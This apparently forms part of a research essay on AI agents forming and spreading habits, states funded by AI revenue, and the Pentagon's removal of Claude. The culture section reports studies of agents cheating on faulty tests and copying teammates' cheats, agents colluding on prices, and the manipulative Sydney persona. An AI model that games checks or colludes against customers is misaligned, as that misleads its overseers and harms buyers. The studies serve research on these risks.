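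Attitudes to AI can change quickly, though not always in its favour. In the Deezer survey, the share of Americans who thought AI was a valuable tool for making music fell by 17 percentage points in a year, to 37 per cent. That is almost ten times the yearly change in support for same-sex marriage, although two surveys a year apart can't show whether the fall will last. Across all eight countries, the share of people who said they trusted AI fell by 2 points to 17 per cent, while the share who used it every day rose by 7 points to 25 per cent.

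## Culture among machines: habits that spread between AI agents

AI has changed speech, writing and music, but people are still the audience and decide which songs to play and which words to repeat. Culture would stop depending on humans only if machines could create ideas and habits, pass them on to one another and determine which ones survive. Most of the evidence on whether they can dates from 2026.

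### Model releases as generations

In early 2023, Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, sometimes took on a character that called itself Sydney. Sydney was moody, defensive about its identity and at times manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about them, so Sydney ended up in the text that companies used to train later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting are enough to make models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, behave like Sydney, and that AI companies now usually adjust their public chatbots to prevent this. They see Sydney as an early example of culture that spreads because machines can easily represent and reproduce it.

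Much of this spread depended on people, however. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote the articles, engineers collected the text, and someone typed the prompt that brought Sydney back. It is also uncertain how much Llama 3.1 learned from text about Sydney, since a model trained on many stories about unstable computers might be able to play the same part without it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a better documented case, in which a verbal habit spread through several models. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. The cause was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI had unknowingly trained to use metaphors about creatures by giving them high scores. The personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread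 to answers given without the personality, and OpenAI later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5. That model mentioned them even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with it.

All this happened in less than six months. If each model release counts as a generation, a generation in this kind of culture can last a few months or less, compared with about 25 years for people. Habits that travel through the public web probably take longer to spread, because people have to publish the text and companies have to collect it. Llama 3.1 came out about 17 months after Sydney made the news.

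OpenAI's staff eventually suppressed the goblin habit by removing the faulty reward, filtering the training data and giving GPT-5.5 an added instruction in the company's coding tool. So people still determined whether the habit survived, but they acted one model generation late because GPT-5.5 had started training before they found the cause.

### Conventions that nobody planned

AI agents can also pick up habits from one another while they work, without retraining. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 copies of the same language model. In each game, two copies paired at random each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a larger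 group.

With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15. Groups of up to 200 copies needed a similar number of rounds. In the simulations, once a group agreed on a letter, it usually kept that letter indefinitely.

The groups also developed preferences that single copies did not have. When the only options were Q and M, copies of one model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, no different from chance. By their third game they chose it about 56 per cent of the time, because they reacted differently to the same mix of successes and failures depending on the letter. Each extra choice of M made M more likely to succeed in the next game. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can also override a preference that individual copies do have. A company that tests one copy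 of its model therefore can't be sure how a thousand copies will behave together.

Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always chose the other letter. With one model, these copies needed to make up only 2 per cent of the group to overturn the weaker of the two conventions. With another, overturning a convention could take 67 per cent. Similar experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25 per cent, so agents' conventions can be much easier or much harder to overturn than human ones, depending on the model.

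These groups made and passed on their conventions without human help, but the researchers decided what counted as success. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) raises this problem about such experiments in general. It also describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could give resources to one another. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among copies of GPT-4o, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. The rules were the same for all three models, so the differences presumably came from how their companies had trained them.

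### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. The agents worked on programming problems with a faulty automatic check that honest work could not pass. Their instructions forbade cheating and allowed them to report the fault instead.

Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, a third cheated in the first round, before they had any example to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that work passing the check would be accepted. Once agents saw that a teammate had cheated and passed the check, 94 per cent of them cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

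Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the latest work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds. Cheating was far more common among agents with a cheating neighbour (44 per cent) than among the rest (2 per cent). Warnings from honest agents kept the overall share at 12 per cent. Rejecting cheating submissions was less effective. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172, but 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them cheated too.

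Models differed in how readily they copied cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The habit of cheating spread quickly but did not last. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32 per cent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 against 32 per cent. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that entered a shared memory or a training set would have a more lasting effect.

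Ideas can outlast a conversation if agents write them down. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) passed ideas along chains of up to ten agents, which kept their files but lost all memory of their conversations. To make the ideas spread well, the researchers had used an AI system to vary them and kept the most successful versions. Some ideas survived the whole chain, while others kept spreading but lost their content as each agent retold them in its own words. A call for AI rights, for example, became a vague promise to take other minds seriously. A short warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely, and the researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

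Agents can also behave alike without influencing one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 copies of one model started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. They chose it independently because they had the same training and faced the same task. Such a match is therefore weak evidence of culture among copies of one model, although the same unusual name among 18 people would reasonably suggest a shared custom.

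### Moltbook

Moltbook, an online forum meant only for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and had more than 150,000 registered agents within three days. Accounts on it founded a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and seemed to be inventing a private language. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of more than 4 million Moltbook posts, found that activity and popularity followed many of the same statistical patterns as on human forums.

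But people could post through their agents whenever they liked. To find out how often they did, Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post at a fairly steady rhythm, and a person who steps in will disturb it. Li therefore calculated

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

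for 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Only 15.3 per cent had a value below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous. Another 54.8 per cent were above 1, which suggests human influence, and the rest were unclear.

Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including the religion and the manifestos, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. One of them, agents' habit of writing about "my human", came from the platform's instructions. After a security breach took the site offline for 44 hours and owners had to log their agents back in, the share of posts with anti-human content fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent.

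Timing is an indirect measure of whether an agent is acting on its own. An owner can schedule propaganda every four hours, and an agent may post irregularly because someone keeps switching off its computer. Li treats the shutdown as a check on the method but explains it in two incompatible ways. One explanation is that human-run accounts returned first because someone had to log them in, and the other is that autonomous accounts returned first because they didn't need anyone to do so. The percentages are therefore rough, although the evidence that humans started several famous themes doesn't rest on timing alone.

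Even the autonomous agents depended on people. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that their owners wrote files specifying the agents' beliefs, personalities and rules for posting.

Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook's agents developed norms of their own. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they converged on the customs of particular communities and objected when others broke them. But *Form Without Function* (2026) found that agents rarely argued. Their behaviour could change overnight when the platform imposed new constraints, but their vocabulary and flattering tone stayed the same. The paper attributes that stability to the underlying models. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) concludes that communities probably came to sound different mainly because similar agents gathered in them, and less because agents learned from one another. That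 could explain some of the convergence in *MoltNet*, though not the objections.

A community like Moltbook also depends heavily on its owners' interest. Li classified 629 agents as autonomous early in the two-week study, and 474 of them posted nothing more before it ended. Many had probably been experiments that people abandoned. In March, less than six weeks after the forum opened, Meta agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

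### What a culture without people would look like

People run AI agents, pay for their computing and retrain the models behind them. Nobody has shown that a convention formed among agents has persisted outside an experiment or changed human society. People have picked up some of the words that ChatGPT uses often, but those words came from its training, not from a convention among agents.

Agents' habits could affect people who never adopt them, for example through prices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents competed to sell goods that cost them all the same. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In runs without one, they watched a public list and matched each other's prices to the penny. If real shops used such agents, customers would pay more because of a habit they didn't know about.

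Human culture could survive alongside a machine culture that no longer needed people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this possible outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider reach than ever, but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. Human music and stories could likewise flourish while most cultural change happened among machines.

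The clearest evidence of such a culture would be a custom that survived the replacement of all the agents that started it. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar standard in examining whether a population of agents keeps up good behaviour as its members change. Suppose purchasing agents from several companies developed a way of settling disputes that appeared in nobody's instructions. As the companies replaced all their models, twice, the new agents learned the custom from those already at work. Agents that ignored it lost business and disappeared, without any person deciding to remove them. Shared training could not explain the custom if identical agents kept apart from the rest never developed it.

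Models change every few months, so researchers could observe all this within a year or two. The evidence would be even stronger if the companies tried to remove the custom and their agents relearned it from agents the companies didn't control.

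## The state and its taxpayers: what happened after oil was discovered

Some states, known as rentier states, have long lived mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that live on taxes from AI profits to have as little reason to listen to citizens as these states do. Countries discovered oil at different, well-recorded times, so researchers can measure how long politics took to change afterwards.

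### How oil money affects politics

A government funded by taxes has to collect money from millions of people who could hide their income or refuse to pay. It can't force all of them, so it relies on most paying willingly and has to offer something in return, such as schools, courts and a say in how it spends the money. A government funded by oil only has to control some wells, pipelines and ports to collect its money.

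Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, describe what follows in three steps:

1. Oil brings the government a large income that doesn't come from taxes.
2. The ruler keeps taxes low and public spending high, which weakens the pressure for democracy.
3. The ruler also spends heavily on the loyalty of the armed forces, who silence the people who still protest.

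*Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2016) models a ruler who each year divides the country's income from resources such as oil between his own consumption and staying in power, whether by buying votes or by violent repression. A larger income pays for more repression and also makes power more worth keeping. But each extra dollar buys less security than the last, so a ruler who is already secure has little reason to spend a windfall on staying in power.

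### Thirty years after a discovery

Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, compared countries that discovered different amounts of oil at different times. A country usually makes most of its large discoveries within a few years, so he could follow its democracy score before and after discoveries peaked. He found that discovering 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq started with, left a country's score almost 20 percentage points below trend after three decades, an average of about two thirds of a point a year.

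In a shorter article with the same title, Tsui estimates the effect at about 15 points for countries that were not democracies when they found oil, which was roughly the difference between Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. The estimate almost doubles when he accounts for the quality of the oil and the cost of extracting it. This fits the theory, since high-quality oil that is cheap to extract leaves a ruler more profit to spend. In democracies, discoveries had essentially no effect.

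A country can fall below trend without becoming less democratic. This would happen to a dictatorship that didn't change while similar countries held their first free elections. The estimates are also less precise when Tsui measures oil per person. This fits the theory poorly, because the same oil money should buy more loyalty in a country of one million people than in one of fifty million. Tsui suggests that politicians may care about the total amount of oil.

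Thirty years may also overstate how long oil money takes to have an effect, because many Middle Eastern countries made their main discoveries before 1950, but their governments did not get most of the profits until much later.

### Who received the profits

Oil-rich countries may be undemocratic for some other reason, such as their history or their neighbours. To rule this out, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with themselves over time, using data that go back to 1800. They looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. In eight, democracy seemed to decline as resource income grew; in 19, the two rose together; and in the other 26, there was no clear pattern. They also found no harmful effect on democracy in their statistical tests. If they are right, there is no lag between resource income and democratic decline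 to measure, and the gradual disempowerment thesis loses its main historical precedent.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and came to a different conclusion. They point out that the 53 countries can't show what would have happened without oil. Most of them became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil became much more so.

Andersen and Ross also argue that the period since 1800 is too long to treat as a whole. Until the late 1960s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. The producing countries' governments then renegotiated the contracts or seized the companies' assets, most often between 1973 and 1976. According to one estimate they cite, these seizures raised governments' share of oil profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

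Between 1940 and 1980, countries that produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold to $500, countries below it were five times as likely to become democracies as those above it.

Oil's harmful effect on democracy becomes statistically detectable around 1980 to 1982 and is largest in the mid-1980s, about five to ten years after governments took over the profits. The effect also builds up over time. Haber and Menaldo had mostly tested for an effect after one year. When Andersen and Ross allowed five years, it was almost five times as large.

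However, this lag may be due as much to events in the rest of the world as to oil. Many dictatorships without oil became democracies in the 1980s and 1990s, while the oil states did not. If those transitions had come ten years later, the lag would probably have looked ten years longer. Andersen and Ross also concede that they can't prove the seizures were the cause.

The average effect is modest. In one version of their model, a rise in oil income of $2,618 per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the effect is assumed to start in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is assumed to start in 1984. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because the model includes democracies, where other researchers have found that oil has no average effect.

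If they are right, oil profits did little political harm while foreign companies kept them. Automation would then create a rentier state only if the government also collected a large part of the profits from AI, which could be difficult for a country whose AI comes from companies abroad.

### When oil prices rise or production falls

Governments can react in much less than thirty years if they are already inclined to. Caselli and Tesei studied what happened after changes in the price of a country's main export, a price few countries can influence. Windfalls had no effect on democracies and almost none on deeply entrenched autocracies, but they made moderately entrenched autocracies more repressive. In Kazakhstan, one of their examples, President Nazarbayev tightened the rules for political parties in 2002, after the price of oil had risen by an average of 27 per cent a year for three years.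 The number of legal parties fell from 19 to 8 within a year. In El Salvador, the ruling party rigged the 1977 election after coffee prices had risen by 41 per cent a year for three years.

These examples are illustrations, and a government can rig an election for many reasons. But the examples suggest that a ruler who already controls the police and courts can use new money within a few years.

Andersen and colleagues studied the opposite change in 36 countries whose oil production per person had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Government revenue started to fall one year after the peak. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive over the next six or seven years. State violence fell sharply only after about ten years. After 15 years, the countries scored 9 points higher on a 100-point democracy scale than the general trend among these producers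 would predict. Countries whose production had peaked since 1980 scored about 13 points higher.

This is the best evidence on timing, because democracy had followed the general trend in the ten years before the peak and then began to rise almost immediately. Another cause is possible, but it would have had to coincide with production peaks in many countries and in different years. The change was modest. Denmark's highest score on the index was 92 and Saudi Arabia's lowest was 1, so 9 points is about a tenth of the distance between them.

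| Study | Starting point | What changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui | Main oil discoveries | Democracy 15 to 20 points below trend | 30 years |
| Andersen and Ross | Governments take over oil profits | Oil producers fall behind other countries | About 5 to 10 years |
| Caselli and Tesei | Export prices rise | Some autocracies become harsher | About 3 years in their examples |
| Andersen and colleagues | Oil production peaks | Democracy 9 points above trend | 15 years |

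### South Korea and Taiwan

Kulveit and colleagues also give South Korea and Taiwan as examples of states that came to need their people more. Both were autocracies that had to invest in education and the rule of law, which, according to the paper, helped turn them into democracies "after two generations", or roughly 50 years. The dates fit loosely, since both governments took their post-war form in the late 1940s, South Korea returned to direct presidential elections in 1987, and Taiwan held its first in 1996.

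The paper mentions the two countries in a single sentence and doesn't separate the effect of education from that of mass protests or American pressure. The example also creates a difficulty for the thesis, because both governments depended on skilled workers for decades while denying them a free vote. A state's dependence on its people evidently doesn't give them political influence straight away. If influence is lost as slowly as it was gained, people could keep it for decades after the state stops needing them. But they could lose it faster, because dismantling a democracy may only require control of the police and the courts, while building one requires a population educated and organised enough to demand it.

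### American taxes if labour's share of income halved

The United States is far from being a rentier state. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) estimates that the federal government received $3,320 billion between October 2025 and April 2026. Of this, $2,228 billion, or 67 per cent, was withheld income and payroll tax, mostly taken from pay by employers. This approximates taxes on work fairly well, although it includes some tax on pensions and leaves out much of what self-employed people pay.

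The other 33 per cent consisted of income and payroll taxes that people paid directly, net of refunds (18 per cent); corporate income tax (6 per cent); customs duties (6 per cent); and smaller items (3 per cent). For simplicity, the example below treats the first two as taxes on capital.

Suppose labour's share of national income fell from 60 to 30 per cent in ten years, which would be far faster than any decline so far, and tax rates stayed the same. Revenue from taxes on work would halve relative to the economy. Capital's share would rise from 40 to 70 per cent, so existing taxes on capital would bring in 1.75 times as much. In the table, 100 stands for today's federal revenue, and the economy stays the same size.

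| | Today | Labour's share halves | Labour's share halves, with a new tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on work | 67 | 34 | 34 |
| Existing taxes on capital | 24 | 42 | 42 |
| Customs and other revenue | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| New tax on capital or AI | – | – | 15 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| Share that comes from work | 67% | 40% | 34% |

Without a new tax, the government would lose about 15 per cent of its revenue, and taxes on work would supply 40 per cent of the rest. If companies kept the extra profits out of reach of the tax authorities, the government would lose about 33 per cent, and taxes on work would supply half of the rest. In either case, a new tax that made up the shortfall would reduce the share from taxes on work to 34 per cent. If labour's share fell steadily, taxes on work would drop below half of federal revenue in the seventh year without a new tax, and in the sixth with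 one.

Economic growth would change the amounts but not the percentages. If the economy doubled over the ten years, taxes on work would raise as much money as they do today, but the government would depend on them much less.

The loss of revenue arises because the government taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, set out the budget in an equation which implies that, if spending and tax rates stay the same relative to the economy,

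$$\text{increase in the deficit} = (\tau_L - \tau_K) \times \text{fall in labour's share}$$

where $\tau_L$ and $\tau_K$ are the tax rates on labour and capital. In their main scenario for the European Union, machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. Output grows by 12 per cent, but the deficit still rises by nearly 1 per cent of output if public services grow in line with what people want. If governments kept services at today's level instead, the deficit would fall by 1.5 per cent of output. Income that goes to foreign owners of the machines would make matters worse, because it escapes taxes on consumption and, under some rules, taxes on capital too.

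Automation could therefore leave governments short of money at first, whereas an oil boom makes them rich. Oil states that lost revenue became more democratic, so a shortage might make governments more willing to bargain with their citizens. But citizens who had lost their wages would have less to bargain with than people in those oil states, who could still work and pay taxes.

### Which taxes would replace taxes on work

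The government could try to make up the shortfall by taxing the remaining work more heavily. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that this stops working as labour's share of income approaches zero. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* gives their formula for the most that taxes on labour can raise:

$$\frac{\text{maximum labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

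where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly people cut back on taxable work when taxes rise. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, for illustration, the maximum falls from 46 per cent of GDP to 26 per cent when labour's share falls from 60 to 30 per cent. That is still more than the federal government now raises from all its taxes, which is about 17 per cent of GDP. So even after the halving, a government could in theory live on taxes on work, though the rates would have to be much higher and workers would be likely to resist.

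Korinek and Lockwood recommend a different course, in two stages. While people still consume most of what the economy produces, governments should mainly tax consumption. This could include taxes on consumers' use of AI, but not on businesses' use, where they would discourage investment. In the second stage, AI systems use more and more of the economy's resources for their own purposes, and governments have to tax the AI capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, since a larger harvest leaves more for people now but slows the growth of later harvests. In their simple model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 per cent a year.

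A tax on consumption would nominally keep everyone a taxpayer, but it would give the state a reason to look after people only if their money came from somewhere other than the state. If the state paid a man $1,000 a month and took back $150 in tax when he spent it, it would save $850 a month by abandoning him. The second stage would be even more like an oil state, because the revenue would not pass through people's hands at all.

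How soon any of this could happen depends on legislators as well as on technology. Weinzierl's comment on the paper, *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), lists earlier innovations in public finance, such as the modern income tax in the early 20th century and value added taxes in the second half of the century. These responded to major economic shifts, and some came late. A government that was slow to tax AI would also be slow to become a rentier state, but it would have less money to support people who had lost their jobs.

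*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes taxing AI early, but the revenue may make states harder to democratise, as happened in oil states once governments rather than private companies received the profits. Kulveit and colleagues make a related point, that redistribution gives the state economic power over the people it supports. These risks aren't a good reason to leave AI untaxed, because people without wages would then depend on whatever AI's owners chose to give them.

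### Democracies that found oil

The comparison with oil is weakest for established democracies, the countries the thesis is most concerned about. Most of the large oil states were not established democracies when the money arrived. Norway, an exception, had been a democracy for more than 70 years when it found oil, and according to Tsui it has not become less democratic since. Caselli and Tesei also found no effect in democracies, although they note that Venezuela has moved back and forth between democracy and autocracy in step with the price of oil.

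People don't lose the right to vote when the government starts getting its revenue from other sources. Since 1964, the US Constitution has prohibited denying anyone the vote in federal elections for failing to pay a tax. Retired Americans pay little tax on work and receive a large part of federal spending, yet politicians court them because they vote in large numbers. This is hard to explain if governments only look after the people who fund them.

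Defenders of the thesis can reply that the state still needed people in both examples. Norway has oil, but it also has a working population that runs its hospitals, staffs its army and pays taxes. American pensioners live among workers who have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Oil replaced only the citizens' money, while AI might also replace soldiers and officials. The oil studies can't show whether democratic institutions would survive that, but they do suggest that a change in revenue is not enough to bring them down within a few decades.

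If it matters who receives the money first, then how a country shares out the profits from AI matters too. Korinek and Lockwood list two preparatory measures that would spread the gains: a sovereign wealth fund that invests in AI, and "Universal Basic Capital", which gives people shares in AI companies. The fund's profits would go to the state, as oil profits did after the 1970s, and citizens would have to ask for their part. Universal Basic Capital would pay citizens directly, so the state would have to ask them for taxes.

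## The state and its staff: AI in the US military and administration

Oil revenue can replace citizens' taxes, but even oil states need people to fight, run offices and judge cases. Kulveit and colleagues think this need restrains governments in two ways. A government's soldiers and police might overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it does too much harm to the population they come from. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders. AI could weaken both restraints, and some governments would welcome that, because an AI system that stays under control doesn't build its own power base, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience.

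The US government's rapid adoption of AI is well documented, partly because a lawsuit made much of the record public. The government's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also tested how fast a state can remove an AI system it has come to rely on.

### Two years of growing reliance

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit that sets out the undisputed facts. The main user was the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

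| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Intelligence and defence agencies start to use Claude |
| March 2025 | The Pentagon starts to use Claude Gov, a version for national security work |
| July 2025 | Anthropic wins a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million |
| August 2025 | A central purchasing agreement offers Claude to all three branches of government |
| December 2025 | The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil, a chatbot website for its staff |
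| February 2026 | War with Iran begins while the military is using Claude |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil |

Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Most other staff got access to a chatbot through GenAI.mil, a site that started with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned the site for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. ChatGPT on the site supports unclassified paperwork for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms.

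Civilian agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. In a 2025 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 571 uses across 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, rose from 32 to 282. But a tool that transcribes meetings and one that screens benefit claims each count as one use, so these figures are a poor measure of how much work would stop without AI.

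People can have access to a chatbot without depending on it. In Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, one official describes refusing to see any work that staff haven't run through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. Such a rule raises usage whether or not the AI helps. Another official estimated that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. GenAI.mil didn't let this official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. If that estimate is typical, the Pentagon was still getting only a small part of the benefit existing models could offer.

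### Who decides what to strike

The military also used Claude in the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that sorts and analyses intelligence and helps staff choose targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web.

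A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten officers shared the approvals around the clock, each would have about 14 minutes per target. The actual time may be longer, because planners can approve targets long before a war starts. The less time an officer has, the more the decision depends on which targets the software selected and how it summarised the evidence. The officer can still reject a target, but may have little independent basis for doing so.

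One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and Amodei said he didn't know what part Claude had played, if any. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. If excessive reliance on AI did contribute, people failed to use a power they still had, and requiring a human to approve each strike would not have prevented the error.

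### How long it took to remove Claude

In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

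Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February, and Anthropic refused the day before. On the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth also announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

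| Part of the government | Time from Trump's order to removal |
|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | Same day |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 4 days |
| Treasury | About a week |
| Pentagon, about 90 per cent of classified work | 195 days |
| Pentagon, all Anthropic products | About 220 days |

The civilian dates come from the district court. Vincent reports the 90 per cent figure, an estimate that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, gave on 10 September. The last figure relies on a BBC report of 5 October, described in 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was part of several systems.

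That also explains most of the difference between the Pentagon and the civilian agencies. The Department of Homeland Security could block Claude with a firewall, and the agency that runs the government's shared AI website could suspend it for everyone at once. In the Pentagon, Claude was inside other companies' products, and staff were using it in a war. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying in mid-March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the tools in use in Iran.

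Rival companies soon took Anthropic's place. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal on the day of Trump's order. By April, generals were calling small AI start-ups, as Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*. By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

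In February, an official told Axios that Claude would be hard to replace because other companies' models were "just behind". By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo that justified the ban, so he had good reason to present the change as an improvement.

### Where the court cases stand

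Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. The district court in California suspended the orders on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most points on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it. It also found that Anthropic cannot change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

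The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reports that this left Claude barred from defence contracts but available to other agencies. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held that a supplier can be a risk even if it means well. It reasoned that Anthropic influences how Claude behaves when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that the law was about sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

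On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. By then the Pentagon had replaced Claude, so a victory would restore Anthropic's right to compete for the work, but the company might not get the work back.

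### Reliance on one supplier or on AI in general

The Pentagon's reliance on Claude was reversible by the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which is whether people keep a realistic way back. Officials ordered Claude's removal, other companies supplied replacements, and courts reviewed the order. The removal took about seven months, even in wartime.

The dispute is much weaker evidence about reliance on AI in general, because the Pentagon replaced one model with others instead of handing the work back to human analysts. Michael concluded that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it, and should use several. Using several would make any one supplier easier to drop, but it could also make AI as a whole harder to give up, as staff build more of their work around it and fewer remember how to work without it.

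The government's interest in Anthropic's best technology also outlasted the ban. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. The district court cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. If a government finds it hard to go without one company's leading model for two months, it would probably find it much harder to give up AI while rival countries kept theirs.

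A better test of reliance on AI in general would be to switch off every model in one military command for a month and record what its staff could still do. The result would probably depend on the year. In 2026 most of the staff had learned their jobs before chatbots existed, so they could presumably have worked more slowly using their old methods, but officers who join in 2030 may never learn those methods.

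### When a supplier refuses instead of a soldier

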